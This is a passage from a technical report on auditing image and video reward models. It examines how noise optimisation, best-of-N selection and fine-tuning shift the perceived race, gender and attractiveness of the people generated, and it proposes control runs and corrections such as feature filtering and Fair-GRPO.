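Optimising against ImageReward also changed perceived gender from female to male in more than 39% of female images, and optimising against CLIP did so in more than 26%. These rates combine all 15 occupations, which include nurses, secretaries, pilots and firefighters. If most of the changes were among pilots and firefighters, they would suggest occupational stereotypes, whereas similar rates among nurses would suggest a more general preference for men.

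The team also ran the optimisation with a negative λ to lower the score. Images of non-White people then tended to keep their perceived race, and with HPS and ImageReward, more of the other images changed to show Black people. This agrees with the scores on matched images, where both models ranked White people highest.

General measures of variety can miss this kind of convergence, because pictures can vary more in layout and colour while the people in them become more alike. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO made SD-Turbo's images for the same prompt less alike, with average similarity falling from 0.382 to 0.246. They measured whole images for general prompts and combined four rewards, so their result doesn't contradict the audit.

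### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues tested whether a reward can override an explicit request. They ran ReNO for 20 steps on 5,000 images from each of three generators, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward. HPSv2.1 also received this prompt, so it should have scored unattractive faces higher.

On PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. On SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. SD-Turbo also produced more attractive faces after optimisation.

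The attractiveness predictor is built on DINOv3, an image model unrelated to CLIP, and was trained on people's judgments of real photographs. It predicted 81% of the labels correctly on held-out celebrity photographs. That is too inaccurate for judging individual faces, but random errors would largely average out over 5,000 images. The predictor could still make systematic errors, such as mistaking smoother skin for a more attractive face.

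The wording of the prompt made little difference to the direction of the change. In a smaller test on PixArt-α, Mannering and colleagues ran 50 steps on 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three. Among the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all that changed age group became younger. The test provides little evidence about race, because the classifier labelled every face White before and after.

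The shift towards women is the opposite of what ImageReward and CLIP did to pictures of people at work. The tests used different rewards and prompts, so an auditor can't assume that a gender shift found with portraits will also appear with occupation prompts.

The experiment shows that raising the HPSv2.1 score can produce images that don't match the request. It is weaker evidence that HPSv2.1 rewards attractiveness itself, since the same optimisation may have removed defects or made the lighting more flattering. It would help to optimise the CLIP score instead, using the same prompt and starting noise. If the faces stayed unattractive, the preference training behind HPSv2.1 would be a more likely cause than the optimiser.

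### How strong the pressure is

Mannering and colleagues report the spread of the scores as well as the averages, so their test can be compared with best-of-N selection. The last column below assumes that the starting scores follow a normal distribution.

| Generator | Average HPSv2.1 score | Gain in standard deviations | N needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.282 to 0.309 | 2.1 | About 32 |
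| SD-Turbo | 0.241 to 0.330 | 4.9 | About a million |
| PixArt-α | 0.284 to 0.348 | 7.1 | About a trillion |

The largest change, on PixArt-α, therefore comes from more optimisation pressure than selection could ever apply. The smaller change on SDXL-Turbo is more relevant to a product that picks the best of a few dozen images. The same 20 steps produced very different amounts of pressure, so auditors should report the gain in score as well as the number of steps.

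Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps, twice as many as Eyring and colleagues did in the ReNO paper. The ReNO paper warns against searching for the best possible noise because the result may exploit errors in the reward model. It combines four rewards partly to prevent this. Using one reward at a time is the right way to find which model causes a shift, but it is a harsher test than the recommended combination. Saving the pictures at steps 10, 20, 50 and 100 would show whether the people depicted change early or only after heavy optimisation.

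The rewards also had different weights. Eyring and colleagues give the range in which most of each reward's scores fall, and multiplying that range by the weight used in the audit gives a rough estimate of the reward's influence.

| Reward | Usual range | Weight in the audit | Range × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −2 to 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| HPS | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| PickScore | 20 to 30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
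| CLIP | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

HPS turned more images White than ImageReward did despite a smaller pull, and PickScore had the largest effect on sexual content with an even smaller pull. The weights therefore can't explain either result, but they may explain CLIP's lower rate of change to White. The ReNO paper gives CLIP a weight of 1.0, 100 times its weight in the audit. The settings could be equivalent if the audit's software multiplied the CLIP score by 100, as some CLIP programs do. Otherwise, the 36.2% rate may understate CLIP's effect at normal strength.

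Noise optimisation is also moving closer to everyday use. People preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO up to 77% of the time, so developers have a reason to adopt it. The main obstacle is the time it takes. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) removes the search at generation time by training a small model to correct the noise in advance, and *Noise Hypernetworks* takes a similar approach. If a product includes such a model, the auditor should test it by generating each picture with and without the correction.

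### Other reasons for the drift

A generator may return to its usual output when its noise changes, whatever the reward. Suppose 85% of the doctors it draws from fresh noise look White. If optimisation erased the effect of the starting noise, about 85% of the non-White starting images would become White, even if the reward had no racial preference. The rates of 76.1% and 89.2% therefore mean little without the share of White images that the generator produces from fresh noise for the same prompts.

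The search for starting noise makes this problem worse because it finds unusual noises that produce a group the generator seldom draws, and small changes may be enough to lose that group. The reversed runs are the best evidence against this explanation, because a fragile starting image should also turn White when the score falls. But they rule it out only if they changed the images about as much as the runs that raised the score.

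One-step generators may be especially likely to return to a default. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one. Eyring and colleagues found that SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo gave less varied images than the slower models. Distillation can also change who appears in the images. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared fast generators with the slower models they replace, using 32 occupation prompts and 64 images per prompt. With SDXL-Turbo, the distribution of perceived skin tones shifted by about 11 percentage points more than chance would produce, and gender bias increased. Two other fast models, LCM and Lightning, showed almost no change in gender bias and smaller changes in skin tone.

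These shifts limit how far the results apply to slower models, but they don't undermine the comparison of images before and after optimisation, since both come from the same generator. Auditors should also avoid generators that have already been trained on a reward. HyperSDXL, for example, was fine-tuned with a reward during distillation, so its starting images may already show the bias under test.

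The CLIP-based classifier is a further weakness in the race experiment because another version of CLIP guided the search for starting noise. The classifier may therefore have labelled a starting picture as Black when a person would have found it ambiguous, and a slight change to the picture could then flip the label. Having people label a sample of the starting pictures would show how often this happened.

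### Controls for the next audit

The audit's control reward, Incompression, isn't learned from data. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses to break each small block of pixels into coarse and fine patterns. Abdel Magid and colleagues say in the main text that the control maximises the fine patterns, but in the supplement they define the reward as 1 − S, where S measures how many fine patterns are present, and say it encourages fewer of them.

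These descriptions are opposites, since adding fine patterns would make a picture rougher and removing them would make it smoother. A smoother picture may have fewer clothing folds and larger plain surfaces, which could affect the measurement of skin exposure. Anyone repeating the audit should run both versions and report them separately.

Neither version tests for all the ways in which optimisation could change a person. Four more runs from the same starting noises would help:

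- Random changes to the noise, with its length held constant, show how often people change without any reward.
- Rewards for brightness and darkness show whether lighting alone changes the perceived race. Zhai and colleagues used such rewards to expose reward hacking, and the darkness reward produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt.
- The tested reward with a negative λ shows whether the change reverses.
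- The tested reward on starting noises found by random sampling shows whether the CLIP-based search made the images fragile.

The auditor should compare the runs at the same amount of visible change, because equal distances in noise can have very different effects on the image. In this invented example, each run starts from the same 100 pictures of Black-looking doctors and changes them by a similar amount.

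| Run | Pictures that became White |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 30 |
| Brightness reward | 45 |
| HPS raised | 85 |
| HPS lowered | 10 |

Random changes account for about 30 of the 85 pictures in which optimising against HPS made the person look White, and brighter lighting might account for another 15. The remaining 40 would be fairly strong evidence that HPS rewards White-looking faces or something closely associated with them. If random changes had produced 80 such pictures, the HPS result would be very weak evidence of that preference.

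A held-out reward can't replace these controls. When Eyring and colleagues optimised for three of four rewards and measured the fourth, the held-out score rose for 74% to 98% of images, depending on the generator and reward. This suggests that the images improved in some general way, but scores from reward models with the same demographic bias would also rise together.

### Best-of-N as a milder test

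Best-of-N selection uses the same reward to choose among the generator's images without altering them. For each neutral prompt, the auditor compares the people in the selected images with those in the whole batch. Since every candidate is an ordinary output of the generator, a difference between the two can't come from unstable noise or from images that only an optimiser would find. The test needs no gradients, so it works on a private reward model that returns only scores.

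If the generator seldom draws some groups, the auditor can build balanced batches from the starting images of the race experiment. Each batch would cover one occupation, with one picture from each of the eight groups. Two of the eight people look White, so a neutral reward would give the highest score to a White person about 25% of the time if the pictures were equally good. People should compare the quality of the pictures first, because the search may have worked better for some groups.

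Milder optimisation can still have a clear effect. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) selected images with a budget large enough for about 96 candidates per prompt. Images chosen by ImageReward averaged 1.58 on ImageReward, compared with 0.99 for images chosen by the aesthetic score. The paper reports that random search moves towards the selecting model's bias faster than two methods that refine existing candidates. Most of the gain in *Flash-BoN* came early, so an auditor should test small values of N, such as 4 and 16, as well as large ones.

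Small samples can differ by chance, so Yin and colleagues measure how much two random samples from the same model differ and subtract this from the difference between models. In one of their tests with human labels for colour, the chance difference was 0.16, almost half of the 0.34 measured between SDXL-Turbo and the slower model. For best-of-N, the auditor can estimate the chance difference by picking a random image from each batch instead of the highest-scoring one.

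If the people in the images change under ReNO but not under best-of-16, the bias probably matters little for a product that only selects among a few images. It could matter for one that optimises noise or fine-tunes the generator, because both can raise the score much more.

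## Comparing the generator before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a reward changes the generator's weights, so it affects every image that users later request. An auditor can measure this effect by giving the base and tuned models the same prompts and comparing the people and defects in their images. Score tests and noise optimisation only suggest what the effect might be.

### How to run the comparison

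The auditor first keeps the prompts, random seeds, guidance scale, number of steps and image size the same for both models, so that only the weights differ. If the product has a prompt enhancer, both models should receive the same expanded prompts. The settings should match the product's, which may differ from the training settings. Ban and colleagues, for example, tuned FLUX.2-dev on 512-pixel images made in 10 steps, then tested it on 1,024-pixel images made in 50.

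The auditor also needs checkpoints from several stages of training, because the last one may behave very differently from the one that reaches users. Ban and colleagues tested five, 30 steps apart. For each checkpoint, the auditor records the training reward, a held-out reward, the share of images showing each perceived group, the diversity of the images and the share with visible defects. People should label the defects without knowing which checkpoint made each image.

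In this invented example, a developer tunes a generator on PickScore and the auditor tests it with "a photo of a doctor". Reward gains are measured in standard deviations of the base model's scores. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance, which measures how different two images look.

| Step | Gain in training reward | Gain in held-out reward | Women | Diversity | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
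| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30% | 0.60 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.59 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 24% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 400 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 17% | 0.47 | 15% |
| 800 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.35 | 27% |

At step 200, the training and held-out rewards are both still rising, and defects are no more common than at step 100. But the share of women is already six percentage points below the base model's, which a developer who tracked only quality would miss. From step 400, the held-out reward falls and defects increase while the training reward keeps rising, which indicates reward hacking.

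Because the seeds match, the auditor can also count how many pictures changed from one group to another, although this pairing helps less after heavy fine-tuning.

If the budget allows, a control run is very useful. It repeats the training with the same data and number of steps but with the reward weight set to zero, so any drift in the control run comes from the extra training itself. A second tuned run with a different training seed shows how much the results vary by chance. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that they report results from only one seed.

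Their results also show why one automated judge isn't enough. They had two vision-language models compare tuned and base images for 1,000 prompts. After tuning on the Arena reward alone, FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of comparisons according to Gemini 3.5 Flash but 41.7% according to GPT-5.4. After tuning on PickScore alone, it won 46.1% according to Gemini and 51.7% according to GPT, so the judges disagree about which reward worked better. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the same prompts to choose the best of the five checkpoints and to report its results.

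### From people's choices to a tuned video model

Cai and colleagues traced gender bias from people's choices to reward models and then to a fine-tuned video generator. The reward models, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, are image models that score individual frames. Because the generator makes videos, the results may not transfer fully to image generators.

They began with pairs in which people chose an image of a man over one of a woman, or the reverse, and sorted them by activity, such as baking or riding. HPDv2 had suitable pairs for 26 activities, and people preferred images of men in 18 of them. Pick-a-Pic had suitable pairs for 18 activities, and people preferred images of women in 11 of them.

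This is fairly weak evidence of a preference. If neither gender had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time. The count also weights every activity equally, regardless of how many pairs it has.

To test the reward models, the team used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They scored the pictures against a prompt that left out the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies …". They then subtracted the average score for pictures of women from the average for pictures of men, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the score.

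They then tuned a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 on each reward for 200 steps, using the reward's gradient. Each tuned model made ten videos for each of 294 prompts that named an activity and an ethnicity but no gender. The gender score in the table runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

| Reward used for tuning | Reward's score gap, men minus women | Generator's gender score | Men in the videos |
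|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

CLIP, the starting point for all three reward models, had a gap of −0.07. HPSv2.0 clearly shifted from CLIP towards men, which fits the preference for men in HPDv2. The average gaps of HPSv2.1 and PickScore don't differ significantly from CLIP's (p = 0.62 and 0.41), so there is little sign that PickScore learned a preference for women from Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2.1's training data is unreleased, so outsiders can't check the first link for that model.

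Fine-tuning moved the generator in the direction of each reward model's bias, but the sizes of the changes don't match the tilting formula. Tuning on HPSv2.0 multiplied the odds of seeing a man by 2.4, while HPSv2.1 divided them by 5.8 and PickScore by 4.2. With equal β, HPSv2.1's small reward gap should have changed the log odds about a sixth as much as HPSv2.0's did, but it changed them twice as much.

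Several features of the experiment could explain this. The gaps are standardised, but training used the raw scores, so the three rewards may have influenced the generator to very different degrees. The video generator's frames also differ from FLUX's pictures. Every run also included ordinary training on the WebVid-10M collection, whose clips of these activities show slightly more women than men (a gender score of −0.11). That could have shifted all three models towards generating women, with HPSv2.0's reward strong enough to outweigh the shift. A control run without a reward would show whether this happened.

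The reward's bias also does not predict which groups changed most. PickScore favoured women most in pictures of Latino people, with a gap of −0.35, and favoured men in pictures of Indian people, with a gap of +0.15. After tuning, the gender score fell least for Latino people, from 0.87 to 0.72, and most for Indian people, from 0.86 to 0.25, which is the opposite of what the gaps would suggest.

Results for published video models are also mixed. Cai and colleagues compared VideoCrafter-2 with T2V-Turbo, which its developers tuned on HPSv2.1 and two video-text models. The gender score rose from 0.76 to 0.83 (p = 0.009), although HPSv2.1 alone had sharply reduced it in the controlled experiment. InstructVideo, tuned on HPSv2.0, scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for its base model ModelScope, but the difference was not significant. An auditor therefore can't infer the direction of drift from knowing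 one reward model in the mixture.

The best-supported link is from the choice of reward to the generator's output. The three controlled runs shared a base model, data and number of steps, yet men's share ranged from 61% to 96%. The ten seeds per prompt changed only the videos, not the training, so the study's p-values don't account for differences between training runs. But chance seems unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, and two reward models that the same team deliberately biased also moved the generator in the intended directions.

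Cai and colleagues also measured how consistent perceived gender was within each video, using the share of frames that matched the video's majority label. This share rose from 97.6% to 99.7% after tuning on HPSv2.0. They interpret the increase as a sign that the bias became more persistent. It could also reflect clearer faces or less movement, which would help the classifiers label every frame the same way.

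### Conflicting results on HPS and race

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored White people lowest of seven groups and Middle Eastern people highest.

| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version | HPS, citing the HPSv2 paper | HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 |
| Images | Matched sets from three collections | Separate FLUX pictures for each ethnicity |
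| Prompts | Traits and occupations | Activities in a described setting |
| Measure | Average rank within each matched set | Average standardised score, converted to shares |
| Position of White people | Highest | Lowest (HPSv2.0), second lowest (HPSv2.1) |

The measure used by Cai and colleagues makes their result look smaller than it is. They took the exponential of each group's average score and divided it by the sum across all groups. This gives White people a share of about 10% and Middle Eastern people about 17%, compared with 14% if the shares were equal. The logarithm of the ratio between those two shares is the score gap, roughly 0.55 standard deviations. Both studies therefore report a substantial racial preference, but in opposite directions.

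The version of HPS can't explain the conflict on its own, since White people ranked near the bottom with both versions. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS scored White men above White women. In the other study, HPSv2.0 did the same by 0.61 standard deviations, while HPSv2.1 slightly favoured White women. This is weak evidence that Abdel Magid and colleagues used HPSv2.0, which would make the conflict greater.

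Differences between the images are a more likely cause. The FLUX pictures were not matched, so naming an ethnicity may have changed the clothes, lighting or setting as well as the face. People also rarely write "a White person" in captions, so the phrase may produce unusual pictures. If FLUX draws a Middle Eastern baker in warm light and a White baker in a plain kitchen, the light may explain the difference in HPSv2.0 scores. The matched sets control for much of this, though the images within them still differ slightly.

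The prompts could matter as well. "A photo of a dishonest person" gives the reward model little to match against the image except a face, whereas a prompt about baking cookies in a cozy kitchen describes most of the picture. The choice between ranks and averages probably matters less. A few extreme scores can move an average without affecting the ranks much, but they would have to be very lopsided to move a group from the top to the bottom.

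The results from the tuned videos are inconclusive. For prompts that named no ethnicity, the published deviations imply that 89% of the people looked White before tuning, 87% after tuning on HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. Each figure comes from about 420 videos, so the margin of error is around 3 percentage points even if the videos are independent. The share was also so high before tuning that it had little room to increase.

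The share of White people went up with HPSv2.1. The paper's text describes the balance for White people as improved because their deviation from an equal share fell from 0.64 to 0.43, but that drop again comes from leaving out groups that never appeared.

Someone could resolve most of the conflict without any training, by scoring both sets of images with HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, using both kinds of prompt, and reporting ranks and averages for every combination. If the order changed only when the images changed, the FLUX images would be the likely cause.

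Until then, the matched sets are better evidence of how HPS responds to perceived race itself. The FLUX pictures are more relevant to selecting among FLUX's own outputs, which are also unmatched. An auditor who reports a racial bias in HPS should say which HPS version, images and prompts they used.

### More attractive, younger and more feminine faces

Mannering and colleagues used reward gradients to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with the AlignProp method, and a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT. The face generator takes no prompt, which rules out any change in how it follows instructions. The team trained both generators for three epochs and generated 5,000 images after each epoch.

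Predicted attractiveness trended upwards in both runs and varied less from face to face. The researchers caution that some of this drop in variation occurred because the predictions were approaching the top of the scale.

For the DRaFT run, they also generated 1,000 images from the same seeds before and after tuning. Faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. The changes in age and attractiveness match the portrait edits that PickScore scored higher. In this run, DRaFT passed the reward's gradient through only the last generation step, but every step uses the same weights, so the tuning could still change the whole face.

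The change in race is harder to attribute to PickScore because, as with noise optimisation, the generator may just be returning to its usual output. The auditor should compare the number of changes in each direction with the numbers from a control run. In the study by Cai and colleagues, tuning on PickScore left the White share of the videos almost unchanged.

The sample images also show fewer artefacts after tuning, so part of the rise in predicted attractiveness may reflect better image quality. To separate attractiveness from quality, the auditor could have people label defects in both sets of images, then compare predicted attractiveness only among faces that had no visible defects at either stage.

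The Stable Diffusion prompts come from a dataset of face descriptions, so they can also test whether the tuned model follows the prompt. One describes a smile and specifies a female "young adult". A tuned model that changes the gender or age stated in such a prompt has failed to follow it, which is a different fault from demographic drift. An auditor should report results for prompts that specify an attribute separately from results for prompts that leave it open.

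### Training curves on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues tracked a wider set of measures during training. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a prompt-matching model called ORM, and HPS combined with the detector.

Each reward mainly improved its own kind of measure. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. Training on the detector or ORM raised the object and prompt-match scores but lowered the HPS and aesthetic scores, along with the image-quality score DeQA. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

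Fine-tuning with HPS produced images with the oversaturated colours described earlier, while the detector and ORM produced simple images centred on the requested objects. Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards. In the HPS run, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so an auditor who tested only the final checkpoint would have judged a model that no developer would release.

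Results on a separate benchmark, WISE, are less consistent with the idea that each reward improves one quality at the expense of the others. The table shows the WISE scores for the 1-billion-parameter model and for the 7-billion-parameter version that Hong and colleagues tuned in the same way.

| Training reward | 1B: prompt match | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: prompt match | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
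|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning the smaller model with any of the rewards improved all three scores. In the larger model, fine-tuning with HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the other two, which is the trade-off the training curves suggest. A plausible reason for the difference is that the smaller model started so weak that almost any training signal helped it. Tests on weak generators may therefore understate the harm that rewards do to strong ones.

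The experiments also do not show whether tuning created the distorted objects or just failed to remove them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that measures how faithfully images match reality, the smaller model scored 0.764 before tuning and between 0.756 and 0.784 afterwards. The larger model scored 0.869 before and between 0.854 and 0.896 afterwards. Scores from ArtifactReward, the team's own defect detector, did not meaningfully improve during training either.

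Small changes like these are consistent with a blind spot that leaves defects about as common as before. They don't support a large increase in defects, although an automatic benchmark could miss one. To find out, people would have to label images that the base and tuned models generated from the same prompts and seeds.

### Reviewing a tuned model's failures

Average scores can also hide faults in a model that has improved overall. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward and two checklists. The tuned model won 64% of comparisons with the base model judged by Gemini. In public voting on Arena, its rating was about 57 points higher, equivalent to winning 58% of direct comparisons. The team also reviewed 205 of the tuned model's failures and found the unrequested garbled text and the drift towards photographs described earlier. When a prompt asked for the storybook style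 of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept that style but the tuned model drifted towards photorealism.

The design of the checklists partly explains why training allowed these faults. The first checklist covers whether the requested content is present, so meaningless writing on a napkin doesn't lower the score. The second penalises unwanted additions, but only when a classifier labels the prompt as requiring strict adherence. A missing style does lower the first score, but each prompt has about 18 questions, so failing one reduces that reward by only about 5%. A more photographic picture could easily gain more than that from the preference reward.

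The two faults need different tests. A judge can spot garbled text in a single image, but may not be able to tell from one image whether the style has become too photographic. Ban and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model compare the tuned image with the base model's image for the same prompt, and showed each pair in both orders. An auditor can use the same comparison for any gradual change, such as smoother skin or brighter colours.

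An auditor who reviews only the failures can't tell how common a fault is. The tuned model may add garbled text to many pictures that still win because they look better in other ways. After finding a pattern, the auditor should count how often it appears in a random sample of images from both models.

A generator can also develop new failures while its win rate stays stable. The team trained a second version with detectors for the two faults, and its win rate was 63.5%, compared with 64.2% for the first. The first version clearly lost to the base model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the second on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts. An auditor who approves one checkpoint should therefore repeat the review when the developer replaces it.

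The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking when they tuned Ideogram-4 with the preference reward and both checklists. But tuning could badly damage the model's ability to render text, so they added a reward for legible writing. Even with that reward, tuning Ideogram-4 on the Arena preference reward without the checklists produced a model that won only 27% of comparisons with its base, compared with 51% for FLUX.2-dev.

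## Correcting the reward and deciding on release

A developer can correct many biases and blind spots without collecting new ratings. But a correction can cause new problems, so the auditor should repeat the original tests on the corrected reward, including those the uncorrected reward passed.

### Removing demographic directions from the features

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* shows that the image embeddings, or features, in CLIP-based reward models encode perceived demographics, and it removes some of that information. It first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the features that separates the groups. It then deletes the part of every image's features that lies along that direction:

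filtered features = z − (z · u) u

Here z is the image's feature vector and u is the direction, scaled to length 1.

Suppose, in an invented example with only two features, that u is (0.6, 0.8) and two equally good pictures have features z of (1.4, 0.2) for a White-looking doctor and (0.2, −1.4) for a Black-looking one. The product z · u is 1 for the White-looking doctor and −1 for the Black-looking one, and subtracting (z · u)u from z leaves (0.8, −0.6) for both. If the score is the first feature plus half the second, the correction changes the scores from 1.5 and −0.5 to 0.5 for both pictures.

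The filter also removes any information about quality that lies along u. If sharpening a picture adds 0.5 to its first feature, the original score rises by 0.5 but the filtered score rises by only 0.2. This example exaggerates the loss because it has only two features. Real reward models have hundreds, so one direction usually accounts for much less of the score.

Filtering can leave non-linear information about the group in the features. Suppose that after filtering, half of one group's pictures lie at −1 on the remaining direction and half at +1, while all of the other group's lie at 0. A linear probe finds no difference because the averages are equal, but distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. A reward that only adds up weighted features would give both groups the same average score. But if the groups were equally common, best-of-4 selection would still pick a picture from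 the more spread-out group 69% of the time, because that group has all the highest scores. ImageReward and other models that process the features further could turn the remaining information into a gap between the average scores. An auditor should therefore train new classifiers, including a small neural network, on the filtered features and check whether they can still predict the group.

In tests on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the filter restored most of the race and gender entropy (a measure of how evenly the groups appear) that preference tuning had removed. It also preserved prompt fidelity and quality, as measured by other rewards. Restoring entropy moves the generator back towards its base model, which may itself be heavily skewed.

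The more serious problem may be with prompts that name a group, because a reward that can't detect perceived gender can't check whether an image for "a photo of a female doctor" shows a woman. The retest should include such prompts, and the developer may have to switch the filter off for them. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses a similar switch when adapting CLIP. Its reward always measures how well the image and text match, and adds a term for demographic balance only when the query calls for one.

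### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues want a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted score = original score + β₀ × predicted attractiveness + β₁

Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1. A face with a score of 10 and a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 9.2. A face with a score of 9 and an attractiveness of 0.3 rises to 9.4 and now ranks higher.

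They chose the two numbers by minimising

loss = squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information

The mutual information measures how much a face's attractiveness reveals about its adjusted score, and it is zero when the two are independent. The squared change keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, fitted the adjustment on 1,000 and tested it on the other 9,000.

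| Generator | PickScore's correlation with attractiveness, before and after | HPSv3's correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.19, 0.03 | 0.09, −0.01 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.24, 0.03 | 0.25, 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.13, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.23, 0.08 | 0.33, 0.09 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.25, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.04 |

The correlations for HPSv2.1 and MPS also fell with every generator. A straight-line adjustment can remove the whole correlation from the images used to fit it, so the remaining correlation probably comes mostly from the term that keeps the scores close to the originals. A larger λ would change the scores only a little more, since even removing a correlation of 0.33 completely would leave scores that correlate with the originals at 0.94.

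The paper reports no images selected or generated with the adjusted reward. This is a large gap, because a generator can raise the adjusted score by lowering the predictor's output, and with reward gradients it might do so without making the face look less attractive. The obvious retest is to repeat the noise optimisation for "a photo of an unattractive face" with the adjusted HPSv2.1 score and have people rate the results. Best-of-N selection is less exposed to this problem because it can't optimise images to lower the predictor's output.

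The adjustment could also penalise good pictures. If the predictor gives higher ratings to faces with better lighting or fewer defects, subtracting its output removes some of the reward for quality. The auditor should therefore rerun the defect pairs. Mannering and colleagues call their method a partial remedy, because it inherits the predictor's biases and doesn't keep the bias out of the ratings.

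### Offsetting a skewed generator

A neutral reward does not correct a skew already in the base model. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a reward to favour women, to offset a video generator that showed men 90% of the time. They made 2.94 million training pairs from FLUX images. Each pair showed a woman and a man of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, and the image of the woman was always labelled as preferred. They added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2. For comparison, they trained another reward on pairs in which the image of the man was always preferred.

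| Reward used for tuning | Reward's score gap, men minus women | Generator's gender score | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 0.80 | 90% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The difference between the two tuned generators is good evidence that developers can steer the gender balance through the reward. However, the reward may not have caused the whole drop in the share of men from 90% to 65%. The study had no control run, and tuning on HPSv2.1, which has a much smaller gap, had lowered the share of men even further.

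The correction was also uneven. The gender score fell from 0.71 to 0.10 for East Asian people, leaving about 55% men, but only from 0.78 to 0.39 for Black people, leaving about 70% men.

One objection is that this replaces one preference with another. Cai and colleagues reply that a neutral reward would reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. A neutral reward would only preserve the imbalance, but they are right that it wouldn't fix it.

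The objection is still strong, because the same reward applies to every prompt. Suppose a base model draws women as 10% of doctors and 90% of nurses, and tuning multiplies the odds of seeing a woman by nine. Women then make up 50% of doctors and 99% of nurses. Longer training would make women the majority of doctors too. A reward like this suits one generator, one set of prompts and one strength of optimisation, and a developer who reuses it elsewhere can create the opposite skew.

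Cai and colleagues suggest mixing pairs that favour men with pairs that favour women until the output is balanced. They warn that someone could use the technique to exclude a group on purpose, and urge developers to ask the affected communities what fair representation would mean.

A reward can avoid part of this problem if it depends on the mix of people in each batch. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, propose such a method, called Fair-GRPO. The generator makes N images for a prompt, a classifier labels them, and each image in a category with n members receives

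reward = log[(N − n) / n]

If 20 of 24 doctors look male, each male image gets a reward of −1.61 and each female image gets +1.61. At 12 of each, both rewards are zero and no longer push the model in either direction. Because the rewards depend on the current imbalance, doctors and nurses can move in opposite directions. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward so that balance still gives zero.

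The paper reports that the method made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium much fairer across gender, age and race while keeping image quality high. The method aims for equal shares of each group, a target the developer would have to justify. It also counts each attribute separately. If White and Black were the only racial categories, 12 White women and 12 Black men would count as perfectly balanced, so the retest has to cover combinations of race and gender. The retest also needs a different classifier, because the generator may have learned to produce images that the training classifier mislabels. The training classifier builds on DINOv2, so the auditor should choose one that doesn't.

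### Adding a reward for missing defects

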